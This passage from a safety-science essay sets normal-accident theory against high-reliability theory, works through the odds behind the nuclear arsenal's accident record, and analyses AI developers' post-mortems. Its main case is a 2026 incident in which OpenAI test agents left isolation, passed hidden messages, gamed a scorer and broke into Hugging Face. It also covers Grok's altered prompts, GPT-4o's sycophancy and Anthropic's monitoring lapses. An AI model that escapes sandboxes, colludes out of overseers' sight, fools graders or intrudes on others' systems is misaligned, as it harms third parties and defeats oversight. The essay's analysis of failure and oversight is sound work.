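High-reliability theory can also avoid refutation. Because the researchers picked organizations for their good records, one that has a disaster can lose the label without the failure counting against the theory. The group's members don't claim that their organizations are free of error. Schulman, who worked with the group, wrote in the 2020s that error in such organizations is still a possibility, if not "an ongoing fact of life". A single accident therefore cannot refute the theory either, and a test would require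 someone to say in advance how many accidents would be too many.

Leveson and colleagues blame much of the trouble on Perrow's categories. Perrow defines complexity by a long list of features and coupling largely by example. Engineers distinguish complexity in how parts interact, how they are arranged, and how the system changes over time, and they distinguish coupling through timing, control, data and physical structure. A design can be tightly coupled in one of these ways and loosely coupled in another, so a single position on Perrow's chart may not mean much.

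Perrow's chart also leaves out the hazard. He treats the transformation of materials as a sign of a risky system, and explains the safety of bakeries by saying that their processes are linear. Leveson and colleagues explain it more simply by saying that a bakery holds little energy or poison that could escape. They argue that comparing the likelihood of accidents makes sense only between systems with similar hazards. Mining is low on the chart despite its terrible accident history. Spacecraft are in the most dangerous cell, although their designers favor conservative, loosely coupled designs. Even nuclear plants need not all be alike. Leveson and colleagues say the American plants Perrow knew resembled one another because of a political decision to require one basic design.

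These criticisms of the chart are convincing, but the critics' use of the nuclear record is less so. They argue that Perrow's theory should predict a high accident rate for nuclear weapons, and they count the absence of any accidental detonation in more than sixty years against it. But Perrow had said that system accidents could be very rare, and a detonation is only the worst of the accidents an arsenal can have. Three of the same critics, Dulac, Marais and Leveson, also argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011) that the Berkeley group's conclusions are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

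### What would separate the theories

Several scholars have tried to end the dispute by combining the theories. In *Complexity, Tight–Coupling and Reliability* (1997), Rijpma examined how complexity and coupling affect the practices meant to make organizations reliable, and how those practices affect complexity and coupling. He found that the theories sometimes conflict and sometimes reach similar conclusions about the same case, so each could borrow from the other. Peter Mascini sided with Perrow in 1998, but William Bain also judged the theories complementary in 1999. Rijpma returned to the subject in a 2003 review essay, "From Deadlock to Dead End".

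Perrow rejected a later proposal by other researchers to reconcile the theories by bringing in time. He replied that a system's complexity and coupling do not depend on how long it has been running, and that high-reliability theory cannot explain the kind of accident his own theory is about. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, finds that the core arguments in such debates have been remarkably stable. Critics still complain that the main concepts lack precise definitions. They also object that calling accidents normal or abnormal takes too little account of how much a system's behavior can vary.

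Researchers could test at least one real disagreement between the two theories. SINTEF points out that high-reliability theorists tend to assume that the same practices work with any technology, whereas Perrow thought that local control suited complex systems and central control suited tightly coupled ones. SINTEF knew of no empirical work on this difference. A study could compare organizations that run complex but loosely coupled systems with organizations that run simple but tightly coupled ones, such as dams, and measure how safety changes when managers move decisions to the front line. An improvement in both groups would favor the high-reliability theorists, while an improvement in the first and a decline in the second would favor Perrow.

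Leveson and colleagues want researchers to classify each system by its actual design and to measure complexity and coupling directly. Perrow had asked for something similar in a footnote. He admitted there that his chart might be circular, and wrote that someone would have to use more rigorous concepts to test the scheme on systems he had not examined. Safety engineers have since looked for a metric for each of his attributes.

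A fair test might be to score fifty chemical plants that handle similar hazards for complexity and coupling, and separately for the Berkeley practices, then record their accidents over the next ten years. The scoring would have to come first so that nobody could adjust the scores to fit the results. Sites may vary enough for such a test. Bourrier studied four nuclear plants and found that informal adjustments to the rules were frequent at some and minimal at others, a difference she traced to how each plant was organized.

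Nobody can run such a test on nuclear arsenals, because only a handful of countries have them and the accident that matters most, an accidental detonation, has never happened.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

No nuclear weapon has detonated by accident in the 81 years since 1945. A simple calculation shows that this record is only weak evidence of safety.

Suppose that the chance of an accidental detonation somewhere in the world is the same every year, and call it *p*. Suppose also that what happens in one year does not affect the next. The chance of getting through 81 years without a detonation is then (1 − *p*)^81. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this equal to 5 percent and solve for *p*:

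(1 − *p*)^81 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/81) ≈ 0.036

The record is therefore compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with any risk from close to zero up to about 3.6 percent a year. At the upper limit, the chance of at least one accidental detonation in the next fifty years would be 1 − 0.964^50, or about 84 percent.

| Risk per year | Chance of 81 years without a detonation | Chance of at least one in the next 50 years |
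|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 5% |
| 1% | 44% | 39% |
| 2% | 19% | 64% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 84% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 92% |

Here, "95 percent confidence" means that if the risk were 3.6 percent a year, there would be only about a 1-in-20 chance of going eighty years without an accidental detonation. It does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that the true risk is lower. That probability would depend on what one believed about the weapons beforehand.

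The absence of an accidental detonation is still evidence for the optimists. Suppose an optimist puts the annual risk at 0.1 percent and a pessimist puts it at 2 percent. The chance of a record with no accidental detonation is 92 percent if the optimist is right and 19 percent if the pessimist is right, so the record favors the optimist by nearly five to one. Someone who initially considered the two estimates equally likely should now be about 83 percent sure of the lower one. But if the pessimist had said 1 percent, the record would favor the optimist by only about two to one. Perrow never gave a figure, so the record cannot count heavily against him. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the annual risk is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 years without an accidental detonation.

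The calculation assumes that the record is complete and that the risk has been constant. The first assumption is easy to accept, because an accidental nuclear explosion would be very hard to hide. The second is much more doubtful, because the risk presumably rose with sealed-pit weapons and airborne alert, and fell as safer designs entered the arsenal. If the risk has varied, the calculation limits only its average over the whole period, and the risk over the next fifty years may be higher or lower than that. If only the 35 years since 1991 resemble the present, there is less evidence, and the upper limit rises to about 8 percent a year.

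The years may also not be independent of one another. A flaw in a common design can persist in thousands of weapons for decades, as the vulnerability of older bombs to fire did, and a run of years without an accidental detonation may only mean that nothing has yet exposed the flaw.

The absence of an accidental nuclear war is also hard to interpret, because such a war might leave nobody to write its history. Surviving historians would therefore tend to find a clean record whatever the risk had been. This problem hardly applies to a single accidental detonation, which would leave plenty of witnesses.

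A clean record is even less useful for checking the standards that the weapons are supposed to meet. The 1968 standard allows one premature detonation in a million accidents. If thirty serious crashes and fires had involved complete weapons without causing a detonation, the same calculation would put the upper limit at about one in ten per accident. Verifying the standard by experience alone would take some three million accidents without a detonation. Confidence in modern bombs has to come from what engineers know about the parts and from their tests.

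### Whether close calls narrow the range

Near-misses are far more common than detonations or wars, so they seem to offer a way to improve the estimate. The two best-known reviews of them reached opposite conclusions. In *On the brink*, Tertrais (2017) examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents since 1945. He concluded that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons had been prudent, and that none of the incidents had come very close to nuclear use. A 2014 study from Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, found that the world "has, indeed, been lucky", given how often miscalculation or error nearly led to the use of nuclear weapons.

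Counting cases cannot settle this. If each of Tertrais's 12 technical incidents had the same chance of ending in nuclear use, that chance could have been as high as 22 percent, given that none did. Twelve such incidents in 81 years would then imply a risk of up to 3.3 percent a year. If all 49 of his cases count, the limit for each falls to about 6 percent, but there are four times as many, so the annual limit is 3.6 percent, nearly the same as before. Adding close calls that ended safely lowers the limit for each case by about the same proportion as it raises the number of cases, so a longer list barely changes the estimate of annual risk.

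Evidence about how close a particular event came to a detonation does change the risk estimate. At Goldsboro in 1961, one switch prevented a detonation. An analyst who thinks that switch had a one-in-ten chance of failing would put the risk from that crash alone, averaged over 81 years, at about 1 in 800 a year. One who thinks the chance was one in a thousand would put it at about 1 in 81,000. The two might agree on every fact about the crash, so choosing between their estimates requires knowing how such switches behave when an aircraft breaks up around them. Sandia's count of accidental operations matters for this reason.

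In false warnings and crises, the uncertain part is usually what a person will do. Chatham House found that individuals had prevented disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol or political guidance. The best-known example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 reported a satellite warning of American missiles as a malfunction before he could be sure. Tertrais also credits individuals, but he and Chatham House disagree about whether the next person would do the same. Officers' caution is a safeguard that will probably be there next time if the armed forces choose and train people who will doubt an implausible warning, but the good outcome was luck if another officer on the same shift would have passed the warning on. Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist who helped write the Chatham House study, has argued that in some crises the controls did not produce the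 good outcome, and that forgetting this makes officials too confident about managing the next one.

Disobedience is awkward evidence for both theories. A high-reliability theorist can say that a good organization lets people with expertise overrule their superiors, as on an aircraft carrier's deck. But an officer who breaks a rule to prevent a disaster has shown that the written procedure was dangerous, and if commanders punish him, the next officer will be less likely to do the same. Evidence from realistic exercises would help show how often officers hold back when they do not know that a warning is false. If ninety-five out of a hundred did, Tertrais would have a stronger case, though the other five would still pose a risk.

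Some historians doubt that we can learn from the past why there has never been a thermonuclear war. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?*, an essay critical of nuclear alarmism, says that "we don't really know." Scholars still disagree about the causes of even a war that did happen, the First World War, after reading millions of pages on its origins.

On the evidence from the American arsenal, Tertrais is persuasive about most false alarms, in which several checks remained between the error and a launch. He is less persuasive about the total risk, which depends on the few worst cases, and those are the hardest to judge. A review also includes only incidents that somebody reported and a government later released. The United States has declassified far more than other nuclear states, so the gravest close call of the past 81 years may not appear in any review.

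## OpenAI's Hugging Face incident of 2026: the warnings before it and the report after it

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack. The models ran as agents, meaning they carried out tasks on a computer without a person directing every step.

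Historians had to wait decades for most of the nuclear records, but OpenAI published a technical report on August 26, about five weeks after it learned that its own models were responsible. The report gives dates for the warnings that staff received beforehand and for many of the decisions they made, which makes the incident a useful test of Sagan's claims about how organizations learn.

### Three warnings in six weeks

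OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble at least three times before the intrusion, which lasted from July 11 to 13.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did | Days before the intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules | Not stated | 46 |
| June 27 | A security alert, which they traced to agents in a hacking test | Advised that the test need not stop | 14 |
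| July 5 | Agents with administrator control of a shared internal service | Took the service offline, patched it, and resumed testing on July 7 | 6 |

The agents were supposed to work separately, but in May some of them began leaving notes for one another on the shared service. An internal team noticed this around May 26. The report does not identify the team or anyone it told. On the same day, agents in a separate training run used strangers' leaked credentials to write to Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July intrusion, but anyone who noticed it would have had a fairly specific warning about where the models might go.

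The responders to the June 27 alert traced the activity to the test it came from and found that the agents were using the service both to pass messages and to get into other parts of the network. The staff on call still advised that the test could continue.

Eight days later, after the agents' activity had overloaded the service, responders found the administrator-level compromise. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet know about the message system or understand what the agents' communication meant. Two groups of their colleagues had already seen it. As with the wrong pylon number at Minot, the information had not reached the people in charge. But better communication might not have been enough at OpenAI, because the people who knew about the messages had not thought them serious enough to stop a test.

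The July 5 compromise was a near miss, and the security team handled the immediate fault competently. It removed exposed credentials, blocked the route the agents had used, and told the software's maker about the flaw the next day. But the models still had the same reasons to communicate, and some had been in training while the messages and internet access were available. Testing resumed on July 7. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet again, and later that day they had a new way to exchange messages.

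*The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page of running updates from OpenAI, explains part of the mistake. It says that the company at first understood the Hugging Face intrusion mainly as a security issue, and later came to see the cause as misalignment, meaning that the models were pursuing something their developers had not intended. The assumption that it was mainly a security issue probably also lay behind the restart on July 7. Finding out how the intruder got in and closing the gap makes sense after an ordinary break-in, but when the intruder is the company's own model and staff are about to run thousands of copies of it again, they also need to know why it broke in.

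### Finding out from the victim

Hugging Face detected the attack, contained it, and announced it on July 16. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

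In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison reconstructs what happened next from a talk OpenAI gave in August at Black Hat, a security conference. By his account, OpenAI began investigating suspicious activity on its own network on July 19. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that had turned up in the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because its attacker had used them. From this reply, nine days after the intrusion began, OpenAI realized that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

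The response on July 19 was also slow. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 Universal Time, but responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents greatly extended their control over OpenAI's own research systems.

OpenAI already had a tool that might have caught the agents much earlier. Its models write out their reasoning, and automated monitors can check this "chain of thought" for signs of cheating or sabotage. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the report, the company ran such monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding work but not on these hacking tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors after the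 incident, when it knew what they had needed to catch. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they had let the tests continue or restart after the warnings they did receive.

### The August report as a post-mortem

In its post-mortem (its own account of the failure, the causes and the remedies), OpenAI attributes the incident to the models, unusual circumstances, flaws in outside software and, much more briefly, the company's own process.

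Most of the explanation concerns the models, which looked for unintended ways to score well, kept going when a task was impossible, communicated without permission, and took on one another's goals. This focus partly resembles operator blame, because the models were the actors nearest to the failure. But a company can't clear itself by blaming its model as easily as a general can by blaming a lieutenant, because the company trained the model. OpenAI acknowledges that its training rewarded some of this behavior and that the behavior became more common as training went on. In that respect, its report is more candid than the Pentagon's account of a man loading the wrong tape in 1979.

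The appeal to unusual circumstances is weaker. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that arose from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. None of these was rare in the test. It had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and its creators had warned that some might be impossible. An outside assessment of the incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents.

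With enough agents, behavior that is rare in any one of them becomes likely somewhere in the group. If there were 20,000 agents and the tasks were spread evenly among them, about 4,400 would have had a task that no model had ever solved. If each of those agents had a one-in-a-thousand chance of responding by looking for forbidden help, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.999^4,400, or about 99 percent. One agent was enough to start a message board, which about 1,200 agents then used. Much the same combination had also occurred in the weeks before July 5, and Brown's "freak incident" at NORAD in 1979 soon repeated itself too.

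OpenAI has a better case when it points to outside software, because the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in a product made by another company, JFrog. But OpenAI ran the product on its own network and relied on it as part of the barrier around the tests. The agents found one serious flaw in June and more in July, after the rebuild. OpenAI itself concluded that no single control should ever count as fully robust.

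The report covers the company's decisions in the least detail. It acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a post the same day, OpenAI wrote that they "should have" done so and that weaknesses in how staff escalated the early warnings contributed to the incident. Only the post, which is shorter and less formal than the report, acknowledges a fault.

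The report covers only technical lessons and leaves the company's handling of such incidents to a separate review, which was still under way and for which it gives no date. As a result, readers don't learn why the staff on call thought the test could continue on June 27, or who approved the restart on July 7. Applying Sagan's theory requires this information. Better training might be enough if the staff misread an ambiguous signal, but not if they were reluctant to interrupt work that others were waiting for. The published account contains no evidence that schedule pressure played a part, but it doesn't rule it out.

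The journalist Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report also left out the instructions the company gave the agents, and was noticeably less technical than the post-mortem Hugging Face published in July.

OpenAI's account became less flattering to the company over time, which counts in its favor. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) described a "highly isolated environment" and said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The statement mentioned none of the earlier warnings, but it called the findings preliminary, and OpenAI had known about its involvement for only a day. The talk at Black Hat disclosed the agents' messages in May and the failure of the shared service in July. The August report added that staff had seen warning signs in May and June. If Sagan is right about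 the altered evidence at Malmstrom, the account there changed in the opposite direction.

### A new rule for stopping tests

On June 27, the default was to keep a test running unless somebody decided it had to stop. OpenAI has reversed this default for its most serious alerts. Its monitors now page security and research staff at any hour, and the staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Like the 1990 proposal by Drell's panel, the rule puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks it is safe to continue. If the alert at 12:03 on July 19 had come under such a rule, staff would have been expected to pause the tests by 12:33 unless they could show that the alert was false.

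The company is also writing down which behavior staff must report upward, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. These rules address the failures of June and July quite directly. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools, and it is building a system that automatically ends tests if nobody answers a page.

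The 30-minute rule is more likely to last if the monitors raise few false alerts. If 10,000 agents run in a day and the monitors raise a false severe alert for one in every thousand, staff will receive ten false pages a day. NORAD's officers coped with a similar number of routine alerts, but a false one did not interrupt expensive research. A responder who has stopped several valuable experiments because of false alerts may start to look for reasons to call an alert false.

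OpenAI also made larger sacrifices. By July 23 it had reported shutting down all work with the family of models behind the intrusion, but on July 29 it found another copy in use. It then paused some training of its newest models and moved staff to security and safety work. When it published the report, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

### Six days on site

OpenAI also let three outsiders examine the incident. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such models under control. They agreed on terms with OpenAI on July 29 and spent a total of six days at its offices. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models in their analysis.

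OpenAI set the period under review as June 26 to July 13, which left out what the internal team saw in May, and the alert and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on July 19. The alert of June 27 and the restart of July 7 fell within the period, but none of the seven questions the two sides had agreed on covered what OpenAI's staff knew or decided. Six concerned the models and their instructions, and the seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the design of the test had contributed. The terms also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies.

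OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the text. The investigators kept the right to describe the terms of their work and to tell readers whether the removals mattered. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They did not see OpenAI's report before it was published, and their task did not include checking its claims.

Despite these limits, the assessment changed the accepted explanation of the break-in. OpenAI had said in July that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and that most were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. A developer who believed the first explanation might have responded by hiding the answers better, which would not have removed the agents' main motive.

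The time allowed also affected what the investigators could find. The original plan was for two days on site, with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. OpenAI invited them back twice to deal with gaps in the data, and by the end they had about 1,300 transcripts. They write that each return visit led them to expand and revise their account substantially. The invitations reflect well on OpenAI, which did not have to make them, but the revisions suggest that the original two days would have produced a much poorer report.

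The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They say they cannot rule out that it misled them. This is another example of the shared failure problem, since the check relied on the same model whose conduct was in question. They spot-checked the results by hand where they could and found errors and poor judgment, but no sign of deliberate deception.

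Fortune (2026) reported that critics asked why the investigators had only six days, why OpenAI had kept the scope so narrow, and why it had not halted the tests when it discovered the message board. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel focused on the days after July 12. Quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, he argued that the public evidence could not rule out that agents had set up a lasting foothold inside OpenAI, though he doubted that they had. OpenAI had said in July that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, were helping to validate its understanding of what the models did on its network, but the METR and Redwood assessment did not cover the attack there.

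The same article points out that OpenAI did not have to publish this much detail or give the researchers access. That is a fair defense of the company, but also a reason not to rely on the arrangement. Even honest investigators have some reason to avoid offending a company whose invitation they need, and the next company may not invite any. The Decoder reported that METR has itself called for independent investigations of such incidents.

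### Pressure from Congress and the courts

Elected officials wanted answers that the August documents did not give. Earlier that month, 51 House Democrats signed letters asking OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic to explain how their agents escaped from tests (Stanciuc, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation, first reported in *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026). He gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions and hand over documents (The News International, *OpenAI faces senate probe after Rogue AI agents breach Hugging Face*, 2026). Other senators sent their own demands, and *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (ABC News, 2026) describes the concern as bipartisan.

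Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on September 30. Hawley said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to testify. The day before the hearing, a legal group sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law. It sought no damages, only an order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious.

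In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, Amos Toh (2026) of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, urged the government to conduct a broader inquiry into systemic failures, with a view to regulation. Such an inquiry could cover the period before the intrusion and the decisions of June 27 and July 7, which neither August report examined closely.

### Slow warnings and a fast attack

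The incident had the interactive complexity that Perrow describes. Thousands of agents that were meant to be separate affected one another through a service that OpenAI had installed for a different purpose, and nobody had planned for this. But the system was not tightly coupled for most of the six weeks, because staff could have stopped a test at almost any time, though they would have lost some results. There was very little slack once the agents were inside Hugging Face. Willison notes that they went from their first foothold to control of several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. Because OpenAI had plenty of slack before the attack, the incident was avoidable in a way that Perrow's normal accidents are not.

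High-reliability theorists would say that OpenAI lacked the habits they recommend. An organization preoccupied with failure would have treated the messages in May as a symptom of a larger problem. One that deferred to expertise would have brought in people who study model behavior on July 5, instead of leaving the problem to security specialists. The theorists could also cite the later reforms as learning from error. The 30-minute rule gives the responder authority similar to that of a carrier sailor who can halt a landing. Stopping a test is nearly always safe, as halting a landing usually is. The carrier rule worked because nobody punished sailors for wrong calls, and OpenAI's responders will need the same protection.

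Sagan's account fits the timing best. The internal warnings led to a patch and a two-day interruption. OpenAI began monitoring all such tests and paused some of its training only after its models had harmed another company. It acted before Congress wrote to it, so legal pressure cannot explain the first and most expensive steps. But OpenAI could hardly have hidden its part in the attack on Hugging Face, which had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on its internal systems is better evidence of openness, because no outsider had detected that attack.

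The incident gives less support to Sagan's explanation that fear keeps bad news from the top. The published record contains no sign that anyone at OpenAI hid the agents' messages or expected punishment for reporting them. People saw the messages, judged them unimportant, and carried on, much as the Air Force's leaders did with the expert reports they received before Minot.

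## How AI developers explain their own failures: post-mortems from xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic

The Hugging Face intrusion was exceptional, but AI developers also publish accounts of smaller failures, such as a chatbot that repeats a conspiracy theory or a setting that turns off a safety filter. High-reliability theorists think a good organization learns most from small failures. The easiest way to compare the accounts is to ask who or what the company blamed, which earlier warnings it admitted, who found the problem first, what it changed, and what outsiders cannot check.

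### Three explanations for Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had to explain the behavior of its chatbot Grok three times in 2025. In February, users found a line in Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot. The line told Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an unnamed employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". The employee had made the change without asking anyone. Babuschkin said that Musk was not involved and that the system was "working as it should", because xAI had left the prompt open for anyone to read and removed the line once people pointed it out.

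This is almost pure operator blame. eWeek reports that Babuschkin also said code reviewers had missed the change, so a second control had failed. The publicly visible prompt was a real safeguard, but it worked only after the instruction had gone live, and only because outsiders happened to read it.

In the early hours of May 14, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. According to Gizmodo, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" made to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the change bypassed the company's code review and that xAI promised additional checks. xAI also published its prompts on GitHub, according to The Decoder (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company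 did not say what had happened to the staff involved. It was the second time in three months that an instruction had reached the public without proper approval, so any repairs xAI made after February had not fixed its review process.

In July, Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. This time xAI blamed a code update. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that the update, made on the night of July 7, accidentally brought back old instructions and was live for 16 hours. xAI removed the old code and published the new prompt.

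Musk, the company's owner, first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". In a later post, reproduced by Maginative, he complained of "too much garbage" in the underlying model, although xAI had said the cause was independent of that model. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) points to a more deliberate cause, xAI's public instruction to Grok over the July 4 weekend not to avoid politically incorrect claims. An outsider can't tell how much each of these contributed. If the deliberate instruction mattered, blaming a stray update spared whoever had decided to make Grok more provocative.

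### The testers who thought GPT-4o felt "off"

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short, and Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin". He compared the second, published on May 2, to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

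The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together the changes seem to have weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. This resembles the pattern Perrow described, in which harmless parts do damage in combination.

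OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test before launch measured it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the favorable results, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

The trial with users was also a weaker check than it appeared, because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the new training had started to reward. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval. OpenAI gave less weight to the testers, who were the more independent check.

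OpenAI's post-mortem is much better than any of xAI's because OpenAI blamed its own decision and acknowledged that the people who had doubts were right. OpenAI did not say who made the decision, how many testers objected, or whether a deadline played a part. It promised to test for sycophancy, to try some updates on volunteers first, and to let behavior problems block a launch even when the metrics look good.

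Some evidence suggests that the lesson lasted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a model built for long tasks saw failures that the company's tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use. But in the same summer, shortly before the Hugging Face intrusion, other OpenAI staff let hacking tests continue after warnings, so not everyone there had learned the lesson.

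### Users who noticed before the company's tests did

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse. Anthropic traced this to three faults in the systems that run the models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) lists them as a routing error, a misconfigured group of servers, and a flaw in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. In the worst hour, the routing error affected 16 percent of requests to one model. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the first fault to August 5. The company opened an incident about four weeks later and thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs.

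In the post-mortem, which Willison (2025) quotes at length, Anthropic admits that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". One reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Another was that Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Secrecy slowed learning, as it did in the nuclear commands, although here it protected customers. Anthropic promised to make its evaluations more sensitive and run them in more places. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, thought the company had overlooked a simpler remedy, ordinary automated tests of the code.

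Seven months later much the same thing happened to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again describes three overlapping problems. On March 4, 2026, the company reduced the tool's default amount of reasoning. On March 26 a change meant to clear old reasoning from idle sessions only once instead cleared it at every turn. On April 16 a new instruction to keep answers short made the tool worse at coding. Anthropic did not at first reproduce the complaints in its own use and tests, and it again credited users with identifying the problems.

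The second bug was hard to find partly because two unrelated experiments hid it from staff. Many employees were also using a different build from the public one, so they learned less about the product from daily use than they assumed. Anthropic has promised to move more staff to the public build and to run a broad set of tests on every change to the tool's instructions. Fortune (2026) reports that users had felt "gaslit" by the company's responses to their complaints.

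Anthropic's failures in 2025 and 2026 had different causes, but both times the company had relied on internal tests that missed problems customers could see. It took about as long to establish this in 2026 as in 2025.

### Errors in the safety work itself

In 2026 developers also began to disclose errors that no customer could have noticed. They did this mostly in system cards, which describe a model's tests and known problems, and in longer risk reports.

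Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had released only to selected customers, and discloses errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security. In the most discussed case, a technical error let the grading code see the model's written reasoning in about 8 percent of training episodes. Developers who monitor that reasoning try not to reward or penalize it in training, because a model might learn to write reasoning that looks harmless. The error had also affected two earlier models. Anthropic does not know how much it changed the way Mythos Preview reasons.

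Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that a separate error had already exposed the reasoning of one of those earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6. Redwood estimates that building a process to catch such faults reliably would have taken a couple of person-weeks, and that checking 100 random samples would probably have been enough. The arithmetic supports the sampling estimate for the larger error. If 8 percent of episodes were faulty, the chance that 100 random ones would all be clean is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had at most a 1 percent chance of finding the earlier error, which affected fewer than 1 episode in 10,000.

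Anthropic also admits it had an earlier warning, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Monitoring during training had shown Mythos Preview exploiting flaws in its tasks. This raised some concern, but the company did not know how the behavior would carry over to real use. It deployed the model internally and later wrote that "we were not aware of the level of risk that the model posed".

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a more serious lapse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarizes the company's risk report. For eleven months, filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on the platforms where contractors rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access. An internal setting had turned off both the filters and the logging, so Anthropic lacked the records that might have exposed the fault.

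Anthropic used another Claude model to search the conversations. It flagged 1,197 as high risk, nearly all of them from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse. The company then corrected its February report, which had overlooked these platforms, and raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". It also wrote that the discovery implied "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Such an inference from a single fault appears in few of the nuclear commands' histories. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) lists further errors from the same document, including direct training on misaligned behavior and agents that ran without monitoring or restrictions while they had access to sensitive resources.

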